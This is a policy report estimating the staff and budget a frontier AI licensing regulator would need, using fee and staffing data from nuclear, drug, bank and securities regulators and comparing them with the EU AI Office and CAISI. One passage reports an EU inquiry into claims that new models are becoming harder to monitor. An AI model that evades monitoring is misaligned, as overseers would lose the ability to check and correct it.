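Nuclear and drug regulators charge companies for reviewing applications and publish the fees, so their accounts can show how costs grow with the caseload, which most published estimates for an AI regulator can't. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves reactor designs and supervises working reactors. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does much the same and relies on safety cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

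### Why total budgets mislead

The NRC had a budget of $971.5 million and about 2,800 staff in the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027, it has requested $892.3 million and 2,606 staff. About half of that request, $460.7 million, is for reactor safety, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. The NRC also pays for a large head office and licenses other users of radioactive material, such as hospitals and industrial radiographers. Part of its 2026 budget increase went on building work for an office move. A budget for an AI regulator modelled on the NRC's total would include the equivalent of all these costs.

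Dividing the spending by the workload partly solves the problem. Cost per application measures the effort spent on one decision, so it suits a law that requires a license for each model. Cost per reactor or site also includes inspections, guidance and research, which continue in years when nobody applies, so it suits a law that requires a license for each company.

### Reactor designs

The best guide to the NRC's review hours is a table of fee caps in its June 2026 fee rule. President Trump had ordered the agency to limit its charges, and the caps took effect in October. NRC staff set them by taking the cost of past reviews, adjusting it for inflation, removing unusual cases and subtracting the expected savings from faster procedures. Each cap has to cover the full range of reviews in its category, so many reviews should cost less than the cap. The caps don't cover pre-application meetings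 or the check that an application is complete.

We can calculate staff hours from the table's dollar figures because the NRC gives developers of advanced reactors a discount. They pay $154 an hour, while most applicants pay $337. The cap for certifying a new design is $33,566,000 at the full rate and $16,968,000 at the discounted one. Dividing the $16,598,000 difference by the $183 gap in hourly rates gives 90,700 hours. The remaining $3 million or so of each cap pays for outside contractors. At the NRC's 1,481 productive hours per person per year, one such review would occupy 61 people for a year.

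| NRC review | Fee cap | Implied hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a new reactor design | $33.6 million | 90,700 |
| Certifying a design that builds on an approved one | $16.8 million | 47,700 |
| Amending a certified design | $9.1 million | up to 26,900 |
| Renewing a reactor's licence | $5.4 million | up to 16,100 |
| Report on a single safety topic | $3.2 million | up to 9,500 |
| Large increase in a reactor's power | $1.8 million | up to 5,400 |
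| Moderate increase in power | $0.8 million | up to 2,300 |
| Small increase, based on better measurement | $0.4 million | up to 1,200 |

The figures marked "up to" assume that the whole fee pays for staff time and none of it for contractors.

The estimates for AI are low by this standard. The middle estimate of 1,500 hours per safety case falls between the hours the NRC allows for reviewing a small power increase at an existing reactor and a moderate one. The high estimate of 5,000 hours is slightly below the limit for a large increase. Reviewing a new reactor design can take 60 times as many hours as the middle estimate for AI.

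The caps support one assumption about AI reviews, that a major update to a model takes about half as many hours as a new model. The cap for a design that builds on an approved one is about 53% of the hours for a new design. The cap for amending a certified design implies at most 30%, which is closer to the third suggested by Australia's offshore deadlines. A regulator could reasonably use the lower figure for small updates, as long as its reviewers agree that the argument for the earlier version still applies.

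A fee can also be well below the cost of the work. The NRC's discounted rate covers only the salaries and benefits of the staff who do the reactor work, so taxpayers pay the overheads. The NRC has also promised to finish a review at no extra charge if it goes over its cap through no fault of the applicant. An AI regulator that offered such terms would need public money as well as fees.

Income from applications can also be uneven. The NRC expected its hourly fees from the power reactor industry to fall from $174.1 million in 2025 to $158.6 million in 2026, partly because it had finished reviewing NuScale's US460, a small modular reactor. A frontier AI regulator with ten developers would have the same difficulty if it depended on application fees, because it would still have to pay staff between applications. Annual fees would be steadier.

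### Staff per reactor and per site

The NRC's 2026 budget for power reactors, including work on new designs, was $682.4 million. That is $7.2 million for each of the 95 reactors, or about 21 staff at $350,000 a person, which is close to the agency's total budget per employee of about $347,000. Some companies own several reactors, so the figure per company would be higher.

Most of the NRC's income doesn't depend on particular applications. It expected to raise $188.2 million in 2026 from fees for specific services, which include inspections as well as reviews, and $630.6 million from annual fees, so service fees make up only 23% of the total. Reviewers are a similar share of the staff in the middle AI scenario, at about 22%, though that looks low for a licensing agency.

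The middle scenario may have too few support staff, however. Figures in the NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* show about 1,590 people doing direct work such as reviews and inspections. Another 1,076 supervisors, assistants, lawyers, finance staff and others support them. That is about two support staff for every three direct staff, while the scenario has one for every six other staff. At the NRC's ratio, the scenario's 115 other staff would need 78 support staff instead of 19, and the total would rise from 134 to 193. The shortfall is probably smaller, because some of the NRC's 1,076 are managers, whom the scenario already counts within its teams.

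Central costs are also slow to fall. The NRC expected to lose about 121 direct staff between 2025 and 2026, mostly through voluntary resignations, but its spending on central functions fell by less than 1%. The overheads were spread over fewer people, so the hourly fee rose from $318 to $337. A new AI agency with 134 staff would also have high overheads per reviewer, because it would need a finance office, secure IT and an inspector general however few reviewers it had. This is a good reason to put the regulator inside an existing department, provided the department can't overrule its decisions.

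British nuclear regulation is cheaper per employee. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records spending of £105.7 million ($143 million) and an average of 658 staff, or about $217,000 per person. Median pay and benefits were £87,184 ($118,000). Britain has about 35 licensed nuclear sites, so ONR has roughly 19 staff and £3 million ($4.1 million) per site. These figures include work on transport and new designs, so they overstate the cost of supervising a site.

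Sites also differ widely from this average. ONR gives some sites routine attention but keeps parts of Sellafield, where old ponds and silos still hold radioactive waste, at its highest level of scrutiny. It can also reduce its attention, as it did for Sellafield's cyber security in 2025 after checking progress against seven agreed outcomes. One or two developers would probably take up much of an AI regulator's supervisors' time, so the middle scenario's four supervision staff per developer is only an average.

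ONR also carries out generic design assessments, in which it examines a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. In 2025/26 it worked on small reactors from Rolls-Royce SMR, GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec. If one full assessment took the 90,700 hours implied by the NRC's cap, it would occupy 61 ONR specialists for a year. At ONR's average cost per employee, they would cost nearly £10 million ($13 million), or about £16 million ($22 million) if managers and support staff were added in the same proportions as at the NRC. The estimate is rough because the two regulators may not examine a design in the same depth.

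ONR had budgeted £8.0 million for outside technical support that year and spent £3.6 million. The design assessments needed less outside support than expected, partly because of their timing and partly because ONR used its own staff instead. This suggests that a regulator with good specialists of its own may need less outside support. It also shows that outside contracts are hard to budget for, even when the regulator knows in advance which designs are coming.

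### New drugs

Salvador argues in *Certified Safe* that a frontier AI regulator would hardly need a budget as large as the FDA's. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, including $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products. The agency oversaw around 30,000 of those products and 40,000 sites that make or develop them, whereas only a few dozen frontier models would need a licence.

Spread over 30,000 products, $4.6 billion is about $153,000 each. This average is nearly useless for planning a licensing regime. The FDA approved most of those products years ago and probably spends little on each in a normal year, while a high proportion of an AI regulator's models would be new. Testing Salvador's argument properly requires knowing what a regulator spends on each new application.

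The FDA's fees give a rough figure for its spending on each application. In the 2026 fiscal year, the agency charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. Application fees supply only a fifth of the money it collects under its prescription drug fee programme, and companies pay the rest as annual fees on approved drugs. The programme therefore collects about $23 million for every full application fee, which would employ about 67 people for a year at $350,000 each.

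Some of those people advise companies during clinical trials or monitor side effects after approval, so the review itself takes fewer. The $23 million is also too high because drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee but still need a review. But it leaves out the taxpayers' share of the cost. Handling an application probably costs well over the $4.7 million fee, but the $23 million is a guide to the cost of the whole system rather than one review.

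### The ratios applied to AI

The next table applies each ratio to the low caseload (10 cases a year from 5 developers), the middle caseload (30 from 10) and the high caseload (150 from 30). Staff numbers are the budget divided by $350,000, except in the ONR row, which uses ONR's own headcount.

| Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI scenarios | 44 staff, $15 million | 134 staff, $59 million | 917 staff, $609 million |
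| FDA medical spending per product, for each case | 4 staff, $1.5 million | 13 staff, $4.6 million | 66 staff, $23 million |
| ONR spending per site, for each developer | 94 staff, $20 million | 188 staff, $41 million | 564 staff, $122 million |
| NRC spending per reactor, for each developer | 103 staff, $36 million | 205 staff, $72 million | 616 staff, $215 million |
| FDA fee income per application, for each case | 670 staff, $234 million | 2,000 staff, $702 million | 10,000 staff, $3.5 billion |
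| NRC cap for a new design, for each case | 960 staff, $336 million | 2,900 staff, $1.0 billion | 14,400 staff, $5.0 billion |

Salvador is right about the total in almost every scenario. At the middle caseload, even reviews as expensive as those for new reactor designs would cost about $1.0 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $4.6 billion the FDA spends on medical products. The exception is the high caseload of 150 cases a year, because about 137 reviews at that price would match the FDA's spending. But that would mean treating every model update like a new reactor, which no legislature is likely to pay for.

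The argument is less reassuring about the cost of each decision, since reviewing a single new drug still appears to cost the FDA millions of dollars. In the middle scenario, the AI regulator would spend about $2 million per case, including supervision and all other costs. That is less than half of the FDA's application fee alone.

Spending per site and per reactor implies 188 to 205 staff and $41 million to $72 million a year for ten developers, which is much closer to the middle scenario's 134 staff and $59 million. Neither nuclear figure comes from an estimate of AI workloads, so this similarity is better evidence than the agreement among the published AI estimates, several of which share sources. It is still far from proof, since nobody knows whether a frontier developer needs as much oversight as a reactor. A developer can release several new models in a year, while a reactor stays largely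 the same.

For the high caseload, the nuclear ratios give a lower budget than the original scenario, because they depend on the number of developers, not on how many models each one submits. They would be a poor basis for funding a regulator that had to approve 150 cases a year.

### Do reactors and drugs resemble AI models?

Nuclear and drug reviewers have methods that AI reviewers lack. The NRC pays for research on problems such as cracking in reactor metals and on the computer codes that predict how heat moves through a reactor. The FDA has an Office of Biostatistics to check how companies use statistics. Some regulators can set a numerical limit on harm. Salvador gives the example of commercial space launches, where US rules cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001.

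The lack of such methods could make an AI review longer or shorter. Reviewers might need months to settle what counts as adequate evidence, or they might quickly run out of useful tests and have to rely on judgement, in which case another 80,000 hours would add little. More staff may not help much when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR found at Anthropic, so it seems wrong to treat the reactor figure as a target for AI.

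AI models are also replaced much faster than drugs or reactors. Clinical trials can take up to a decade in total, and a certified reactor design can remain in use for decades, so a company can tolerate a slow review and the regulator's work stays relevant for a long time. The middle scenario's 30 reviewers would need two years to spend 90,700 hours on one model, by which time the developer would probably have replaced it. Finishing in three months would take about 245 reviewers for that model alone. The money is a smaller problem, since a review costing $33.6 million would equal about seven hours of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure.

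Critics think nuclear review is slow and overstaffed even for reactors, and they have some evidence. The NRC reports that new procedures significantly cut the staff hours and contract costs of renewing reactor licences. Its 2027 budget request would leave it with 18.2% fewer staff than in 2018. If the agency can now do the same work in far fewer hours, its older reviews contained waste, and any ratio based on them would overstate what an AI regulator needs. In Britain, a government review of nuclear regulation reported in 2025, and ONR says it is removing unnecessary burdens. ONR also works with the NRC so that each country can use the other's design reviews instead of repeating them.

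Salvador says that approval rules have held back nuclear energy in the United States, but that it is unclear how much of the decline they explain, since electricity generation as a whole also stagnated. Falling review hours also don't show that the reviews are still good enough. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a weaker review might not cause one for many years, if ever.

Defenders of thorough review argue that the effort should match the harm a mistake could cause. They have a strong example in drug law. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that nobody had tested for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. About 25 years later, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey rejected an application for thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. This history supports having a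 regulator that can refuse applications. It is weaker evidence for a large staff, because thalidomide was rejected by a capable reviewer who was not satisfied with the application and had the power to refuse it.

The argument about harm does apply to frontier AI. If a government wants a risk limit as strict as the one in Buhl and colleagues' example, a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster per year, 1,500 hours looks low compared with what the NRC allows for a modest change to one reactor.

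Limits on review hours would keep the budget predictable, but some commenters on the NRC's caps feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap and that applicants would have a reason to delay. The NRC disagreed. It expects the caps to push staff to find the important safety issues early, and it can raise a cap when the applicant causes delays or extra work. That may work for reactors, where reviewers have a good idea of where the important issues are. In an AI review, the problem may be a single survey question that nobody notices until late in the review, so a fixed cap seems unwise until the regulator has completed enough reviews to know how many hours they usually take.

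The NRC's reports on single safety topics may be the most useful model for AI. A nuclear company can have one report approved and then rely on it in later applications, which should make those applications quicker to review. An AI developer could, for instance, have a report on its system for monitoring AI agents approved, then submit only the changes with each new model. The NRC takes up to 9,500 hours to review one of its single-topic reports, nearly twice the high estimate for an AI safety case.

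If each of the 15 new models in the middle caseload needed 9,500 hours and each of the 15 updates needed half as much, the regulator would need 144 reviewers instead of 30. With the scenario's other assumptions unchanged, it would have about 267 staff and cost $110 million a year. That budget is more prudent than $59 million if the regulator expects that developers will no longer be able to show that their models are too weak to be dangerous.

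## What do bank and securities supervisors spend on each firm?

Bank regulators also grant licences, but they spend far more time supervising the banks that already have one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) licenses and supervises national banks in the United States. The OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* estimates 49 full-time staff for licences, mergers and similar approvals in the 2026 fiscal year, and 2,455 for supervision. The split is much more even in the middle AI scenario, with 30 people reviewing cases and 40 on continuing supervision.

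### How continuing supervision works

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as access to a company's information combined with discretion to act on it. Officials can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and look at a new product before its release. If something worries them, they can start with informal advice, then require changes or delay a launch. Wills proposes that the law forbid certain AI activities, such as training above a computation threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. This would still be a kind of licence, which officials could revoke in extreme cases, but most of their work would come after granting it.

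The Federal Reserve shares the supervision of US banks with the OCC and state regulators. To supervise large banks, its staff regularly meet managers, read internal risk reports and exchange information with other regulators. They also examine particular subjects in depth, sometimes at several banks at once to compare them. An AI regulator could do the same with, for example, the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. It could write the tests once and use them at every company.

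Wills thinks supervision suits frontier AI because fixed rules would soon be out of date and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could also find out about models that a developer uses only internally, which a licence tied to public release would miss. Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision should be used only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. It concludes that frontier developers meet all three conditions. The last seems the most doubtful, since METR's staff have had unusually good access to Anthropic and still found much of the evidence ambiguous.

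Supervision can also fail in ways that more staff won't fix. Officials may defer too much to a company that could offer them a much better-paid job, or use their discretion arbitrarily. Their remit may expand to less important problems, and hackers may target the secrets they hold. Some of the usual remedies take up staff time. For example, moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years stops them from getting too close to one company, but they then have to learn how the new firm works.

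Wills suggests that governments could attract good people by offering public service and real decision-making power, even if they can't match industry pay. The OCC also pays fairly well. In 2025 it spent an average of about $182,000 on salaries per full-time employee, which is not far below the top of CAISI's advertised range. It can afford this partly because about 94% of its income comes from charges on banks and none from Congress, and the head of the agency decides how to spend it.

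### Supervisors per bank

At the end of September 2025, the OCC supervised 961 banks and savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks. Its 2026 estimates of 2,767 staff and $1.2 billion work out to 2.7 staff and $1.2 million per institution. At that ratio, a regulator would have 27 staff for ten AI developers, but most of the banks the OCC supervises are small and need little attention.

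Spreading the cost by bank assets gives a very different estimate. The OCC spent $7.14 for every $100,000 of bank assets in 2025, so a bank with $200 billion in assets would account for about $14 million, or 38 staff. That is probably too high, because checking a risk policy doesn't take twice as long when the bank is twice as large.

Counts of actual teams are more useful. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. In 2021 it planned a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank, which was much smaller than those eight but growing fast. These counts exclude other regulators' staff at the same bank, so the total number of supervisors per bank is higher. The Federal Reserve teams alone are about three times the size of METR's six-person group at Anthropic.

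The next table gives each AI developer 15 to 20 supervisors and leaves the other assumptions in the three scenarios alone.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Supervision staff, original scenario | 10 | 40 | 180 |
| Supervision staff at 15 to 20 each | 75 to 100 | 150 to 200 | 450 to 600 |
| Total staff | 116 to 143 | 263 to 321 | 1,232 to 1,407 |
| Annual budget | $37 million to $46 million | $109 million to $131 million | $767 million to $854 million |

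In the middle scenario, the budget roughly doubles. Some of the increase is double counting, because bank teams examine banks as well as monitoring them routinely. If teams of 15 could also review all the safety cases, the regulator wouldn't need its 30 separate reviewers and the budget would be about $95 million. But supervisors who helped a developer fix its safety case might then have to judge it, which is a good reason to keep at least some separate reviewers.

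An AI developer may need fewer supervisors than a giant bank, because a bank has many lines of business while a developer has a few main models and the systems around them. But bank examiners have standard measures of capital and liquidity (how easily a bank can pay out cash), and AI supervisors have no measures as well established.

The best plan may be to put large teams only at the leading companies, which seems more sensible than putting four people at every developer regardless of size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made more than half the models on Epoch AI's list. If each had 15 supervisors and the other seven developers had four each, the regulator would have 73 supervisors, about 173 staff and a budget of $74 million.

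Bank examiners make up 66% of the OCC's 3,138 employees (OCC, 2026), while reviewers and supervisors make up only 52% of the middle scenario's staff. By this comparison, the scenario already allows plenty of people for law, guidance and support, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures suggested it allowed too few.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's unusually detailed review of its own supervision is a good test of whether having adequate staff is enough to supervise a bank well.

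The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve's hours of supervision at the bank had been falling since 2017, and the pandemic reduced them further in 2020. Across the banking system, the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the assets of US banks grew by 37%.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began to build a larger team only after the bank moved into the Federal Reserve's programme for banks with more than $100 billion in February 2021. It asked for 12 more people in March, for a total of 20, and the Federal Reserve Board's staff approved the request in June. By December 2022 the team had only 15 people.

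In November 2021 the new team told the bank that its liquidity management fell short, and in May 2022 it reported serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit. On 1 December 2022 the team warned senior Federal Reserve officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession, and that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. The bank ended the year with 31 unresolved findings. On 9 March 2023 depositors took out more than $40 billion, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the next morning.

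The supervisors were slow to act on what they knew. In autumn 2021 they considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but decided they lacked the evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The bank did not receive the lower rating until August 2022. That rating should normally have led to an informal enforcement agreement, but officials were still drafting it when the bank failed.

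Examiners had also noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, yet issued no formal finding until November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes the whole approach as "too deliberative" and too focused on accumulating evidence. Staff told reviewers they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No formal policy required either, and the pressure's effect on this bank is hard to judge, according to the review.

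More examiners would probably have helped before 2021. The Federal Reserve thinks it had too few resources for supervising the bank in those years, and says its examiners may have lacked experience with such a complex firm. By 2022, extra examiners might mostly have produced more findings. When the bank failed, about a dozen of the 31 open findings concerned computer systems and data, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared some of this supervision to management consulting, and argued that examiners should concentrate on the core risks that cause banks to fail.

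An AI regulator could face the same delays sooner. One large training run can take a developer over a threshold, so a team that is still short of staff 18 months after its approval could miss several generations of models. The regulator should start monitoring a company before it reaches the threshold, even if that means paying for a few supervisors it turns out not to need. It should also decide in advance which findings would hold up a release, so that supervisors don't have to win an internal argument each time. Neither measure would cost much compared with employing 150 supervisors.

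### The plan for a FINRA for AI

The most prominent American proposals of 2026 borrow from securities regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it.

In July, Hassabis proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He runs Google DeepMind, which the body would regulate. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would amount to a licence for each model. The body would choose which models to cover by their test scores instead of by computation, and could coordinate a slowdown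 among the leading developers. Hassabis wants "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, but gives no budget or headcount.

A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would assess models, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The plan followed complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI about improvised government action, including export controls that had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily.

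Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised Hassabis's version of a FINRA for AI, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists Senator Dave McCormick as a backer. Fortune (2026) suggested it might appeal to the White House because the administration has repeatedly rejected AI licensing and industry would fund the body. In September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still said only that the administration was reportedly considering such a body.

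FINRA's size is little help in planning a frontier AI regulator. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) gives operating expenses of $1.2 billion and a budgeted headcount of 3,812, down from 4,382 in 2025 after voluntary buyouts and a reorganisation. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts membership at about 3,200 firms. That is 1.2 staff and $383,000 per firm. At the same ratios, a regulator overseeing ten AI developers would have 12 staff and less than $4 million.

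FINRA can manage with so few staff because it doesn't look closely at every firm each year. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations, enough for about three in ten members, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by specific concerns. Its computers also process an average of 885 billion market events a day. They can do this because trades arrive as standard records, whereas people have to read each safety case.

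The 30-day review would need many more people than FINRA's ratio implies. Reviewing a new model takes 2,000 hours in the middle estimate, and one reviewer has about 120 productive hours in 30 days. Each model would therefore need 16 or 17 reviewers for the whole period. Six models in the same month would need almost 100 reviewers, more than three times the number in the middle scenario. Hassabis doesn't say what would happen if the reviewers ran out of time.

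Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives one of the few cost figures in this debate, about $1 million a year to employ a good AI engineer. If each of the middle scenario's 70 reviewers and supervisors cost that much, its budget would rise from $59 million to about $105 million, not counting their office costs. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA-style body in April, thinks pay is one of the main reasons to make it private. Congress could give a government agency the same freedom to hire, but in practice it doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million. The OCC's salaries support Thomas's argument, because its average pay is far below $1 million even though it is funded by fees and controls its own spending.

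A private body would still need a public supervisor with its own staff. Thomas would have the government supervisor approve the rules and the budget, hear appeals, punish serious violations and decide which developers to cover. That would probably mean expanding CAISI, which would reduce the saving to taxpayers. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

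Independence would also be harder to protect than at FINRA. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, largely according to their revenue, trading and number of brokers, and aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve. An AI body might get most of its money from three or four companies, and losing one could force it to cut staff. Thomas would instead charge computing providers, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Thomas would also have independent board members outnumber those from industry. The levy could be small, since about 0.3% of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure would raise $105 million a year. But it would not entirely remove the conflict of interest, because Google is both a frontier developer and one of the largest computing providers.

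## How far do today's AI institutes fall short?

Thomas's plan would rely on an expanded CAISI, and a European or British licensing law would probably build on the EU AI Office or UK AISI. Of the three, CAISI is furthest from the middle scenario's 134 staff and $59 million a year. It had about a quarter of that money in 2026 and may have less now. The EU AI Office has roughly half the people it would need in the two units that enforce the AI Act. UK AISI may already have enough people, but it hired them to test models and do research, and a regulator also needs lawyers, licensing officials and investigators.

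### The EU AI Office

Counts of the office's staff in 2026 range from 36 to more than 140 because they cover different parts of it. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people at the end of July. Virkkunen had earlier counted over 40 in the AI safety unit. A September figure from the New York Times, cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, was about 40. These three counts presumably cover the same unit, and the small differences could come from turnover or from whether they include staff on loan from national governments.

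A second unit handles AI regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the two units, so the second has 30 to 35. The office's other 70 or so people do other work, including innovation policy.

The fairest comparison for the middle scenario is the current 71 staff, because they include people who work on the law as well as people who study the models. The scenario's 134 staff are 1.9 times as many. The figure of 71 is slightly high, since the compliance unit presumably spends some of its time on parts of the Act unrelated to frontier models.

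The gap is wider for technical work. If each of the 40 people in the safety unit had 1,481 productive hours a year, they would have about 59,000 hours in total. Reviewing the middle scenario's 30 safety cases would take 45,000 of those hours. That would leave about ten people's time to supervise ten developers, whereas the scenario assigns 40 people to that job.

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the office is expanding by 38 people, while Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two enforcement units during 2027. These are probably the same expansion, so adding them would count the new staff twice. With 40 more people, the two units would have 111, and the middle scenario would be only 1.2 times their size.

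That may be too optimistic. If these are the 38 posts the Commission requested in its Digital Omnibus proposal, the staff will spend much of their time supervising AI products rather than working on the dangers of frontier models.

The Commission does not appear to publish a separate annual budget for the two units. At its average cost of €146,000 a person, 71 people would cost about €10 million ($12 million) a year. Comparing that with the middle scenario's $59 million would exaggerate the shortfall, because the Commission pays much less than an American regulator would have to pay.

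### Enforcement since August

The Commission first sent information requests to more than 30 companies after its powers took effect on 2 August. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and it needs staff to read them.

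By late November the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or an order to restrict a model. This is weak evidence of understaffing, because four months is a short time and new enforcers normally start by asking questions.

Some criticism of the office also concerns problems that more staff would not have fixed. The Next Web reports that, before August, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. They had no legal power to demand it. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a corporate blog. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it is unclear how far the office could have acted on the hack even with a much larger team.

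Staff numbers matter more for a complaint that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made in an open letter to EU leaders. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for instance on computing and test results. In the middle estimate, checking evidence and repeating tests take 900 of the 1,500 hours per case. An office that skipped this work could manage with a much smaller team, but it would be relying on developers' own claims for most of what mattered.

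### CAISI

CAISI's budget of roughly $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year included borrowed money. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the Institute for Progress counts another $5 million, which is half of a $10 million loan for 2025 and 2026 from a federal technology fund. In the text reproduced by Federal Budget IQ, lawmakers set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for CAISI's share.

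President Trump asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* divides this into a base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. The extra $1 million seems to be an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, so the two figures describe the same request.

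The increase would create 34 posts, which NIST counts as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because it takes time to fill them. Twenty-nine are for scientists, engineers and other technical staff, including two senior specialists in offensive hacking, and five are for managers, analysts and administrators. None is for a lawyer, an inspector or an investigator. NIST asked for a larger testing centre, so approving the whole request would not bring CAISI much closer to being able to issue licences.

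About a third of CAISI's new money would go on pay and benefits, and most of the rest on contracts, outside services, equipment and utilities. In the middle scenario, pay and benefits take almost four-fifths of the budget. CAISI's money therefore pays for fewer staff than the same sum would in the scenarios.

CAISI does not appear to publish its headcount. At the cost per person implied by the Institute for Progress's limited centre, $15 million would pay for about 33 people. NIST's submission also shows 82 full-time equivalents for AI in 2026, but that figure covers the agency's entire AI programme and is probably more than twice CAISI's headcount.

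With the increase, NIST planned to publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the targets were four and five. In the middle scenario, the regulator would decide on 15 new models and 15 major updates every year, and each decision would take more work than a report because it could be appealed.

### What Congress has done since

Congress has not settled CAISI's budget for 2027. A stopgap law is funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under a stopgap, agencies normally keep spending at about the previous year's rate. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Unless some of it is left over, CAISI may now have $10 million or $11 million a year, less than a fifth of what the middle scenario costs.

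The funding bills do not guarantee much more money. Gates and Szakal report that the House version would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, 14% less than in 2026 and slightly less than the president requested. A larger CAISI would have to take money from other laboratories already facing cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion in total for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI.

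A different bill would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits later funding, and this one is for less than the president requested. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The House Science Committee then approved the bill 29 to 0. The bill will lapse in January, when a new Congress takes over, unless both chambers pass it first.

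With $100 million a year, CAISI could have carried out the Institute for Progress's entire $84 million plan, but it would still have had less than the $122 million to $136 million that an equipped CAISI with licensing powers might need.

The administration could find some money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account, then roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $59 million would take about 6% of the flexible part. Other agencies could also lend staff or pay CAISI to test models for them, though the institute thinks these measures would not be enough even for the limited centre it proposes.

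CAISI probably has more urgent problems than money. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If it doesn't resume publishing, it will miss even the lower target of four reports a year. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If CAISI has about 33 people, that is nearly a tenth of its staff. A licensing regulator that reported to the White House would find it hard to convince developers, or anyone else, that its decisions weren't political.

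### UK AISI

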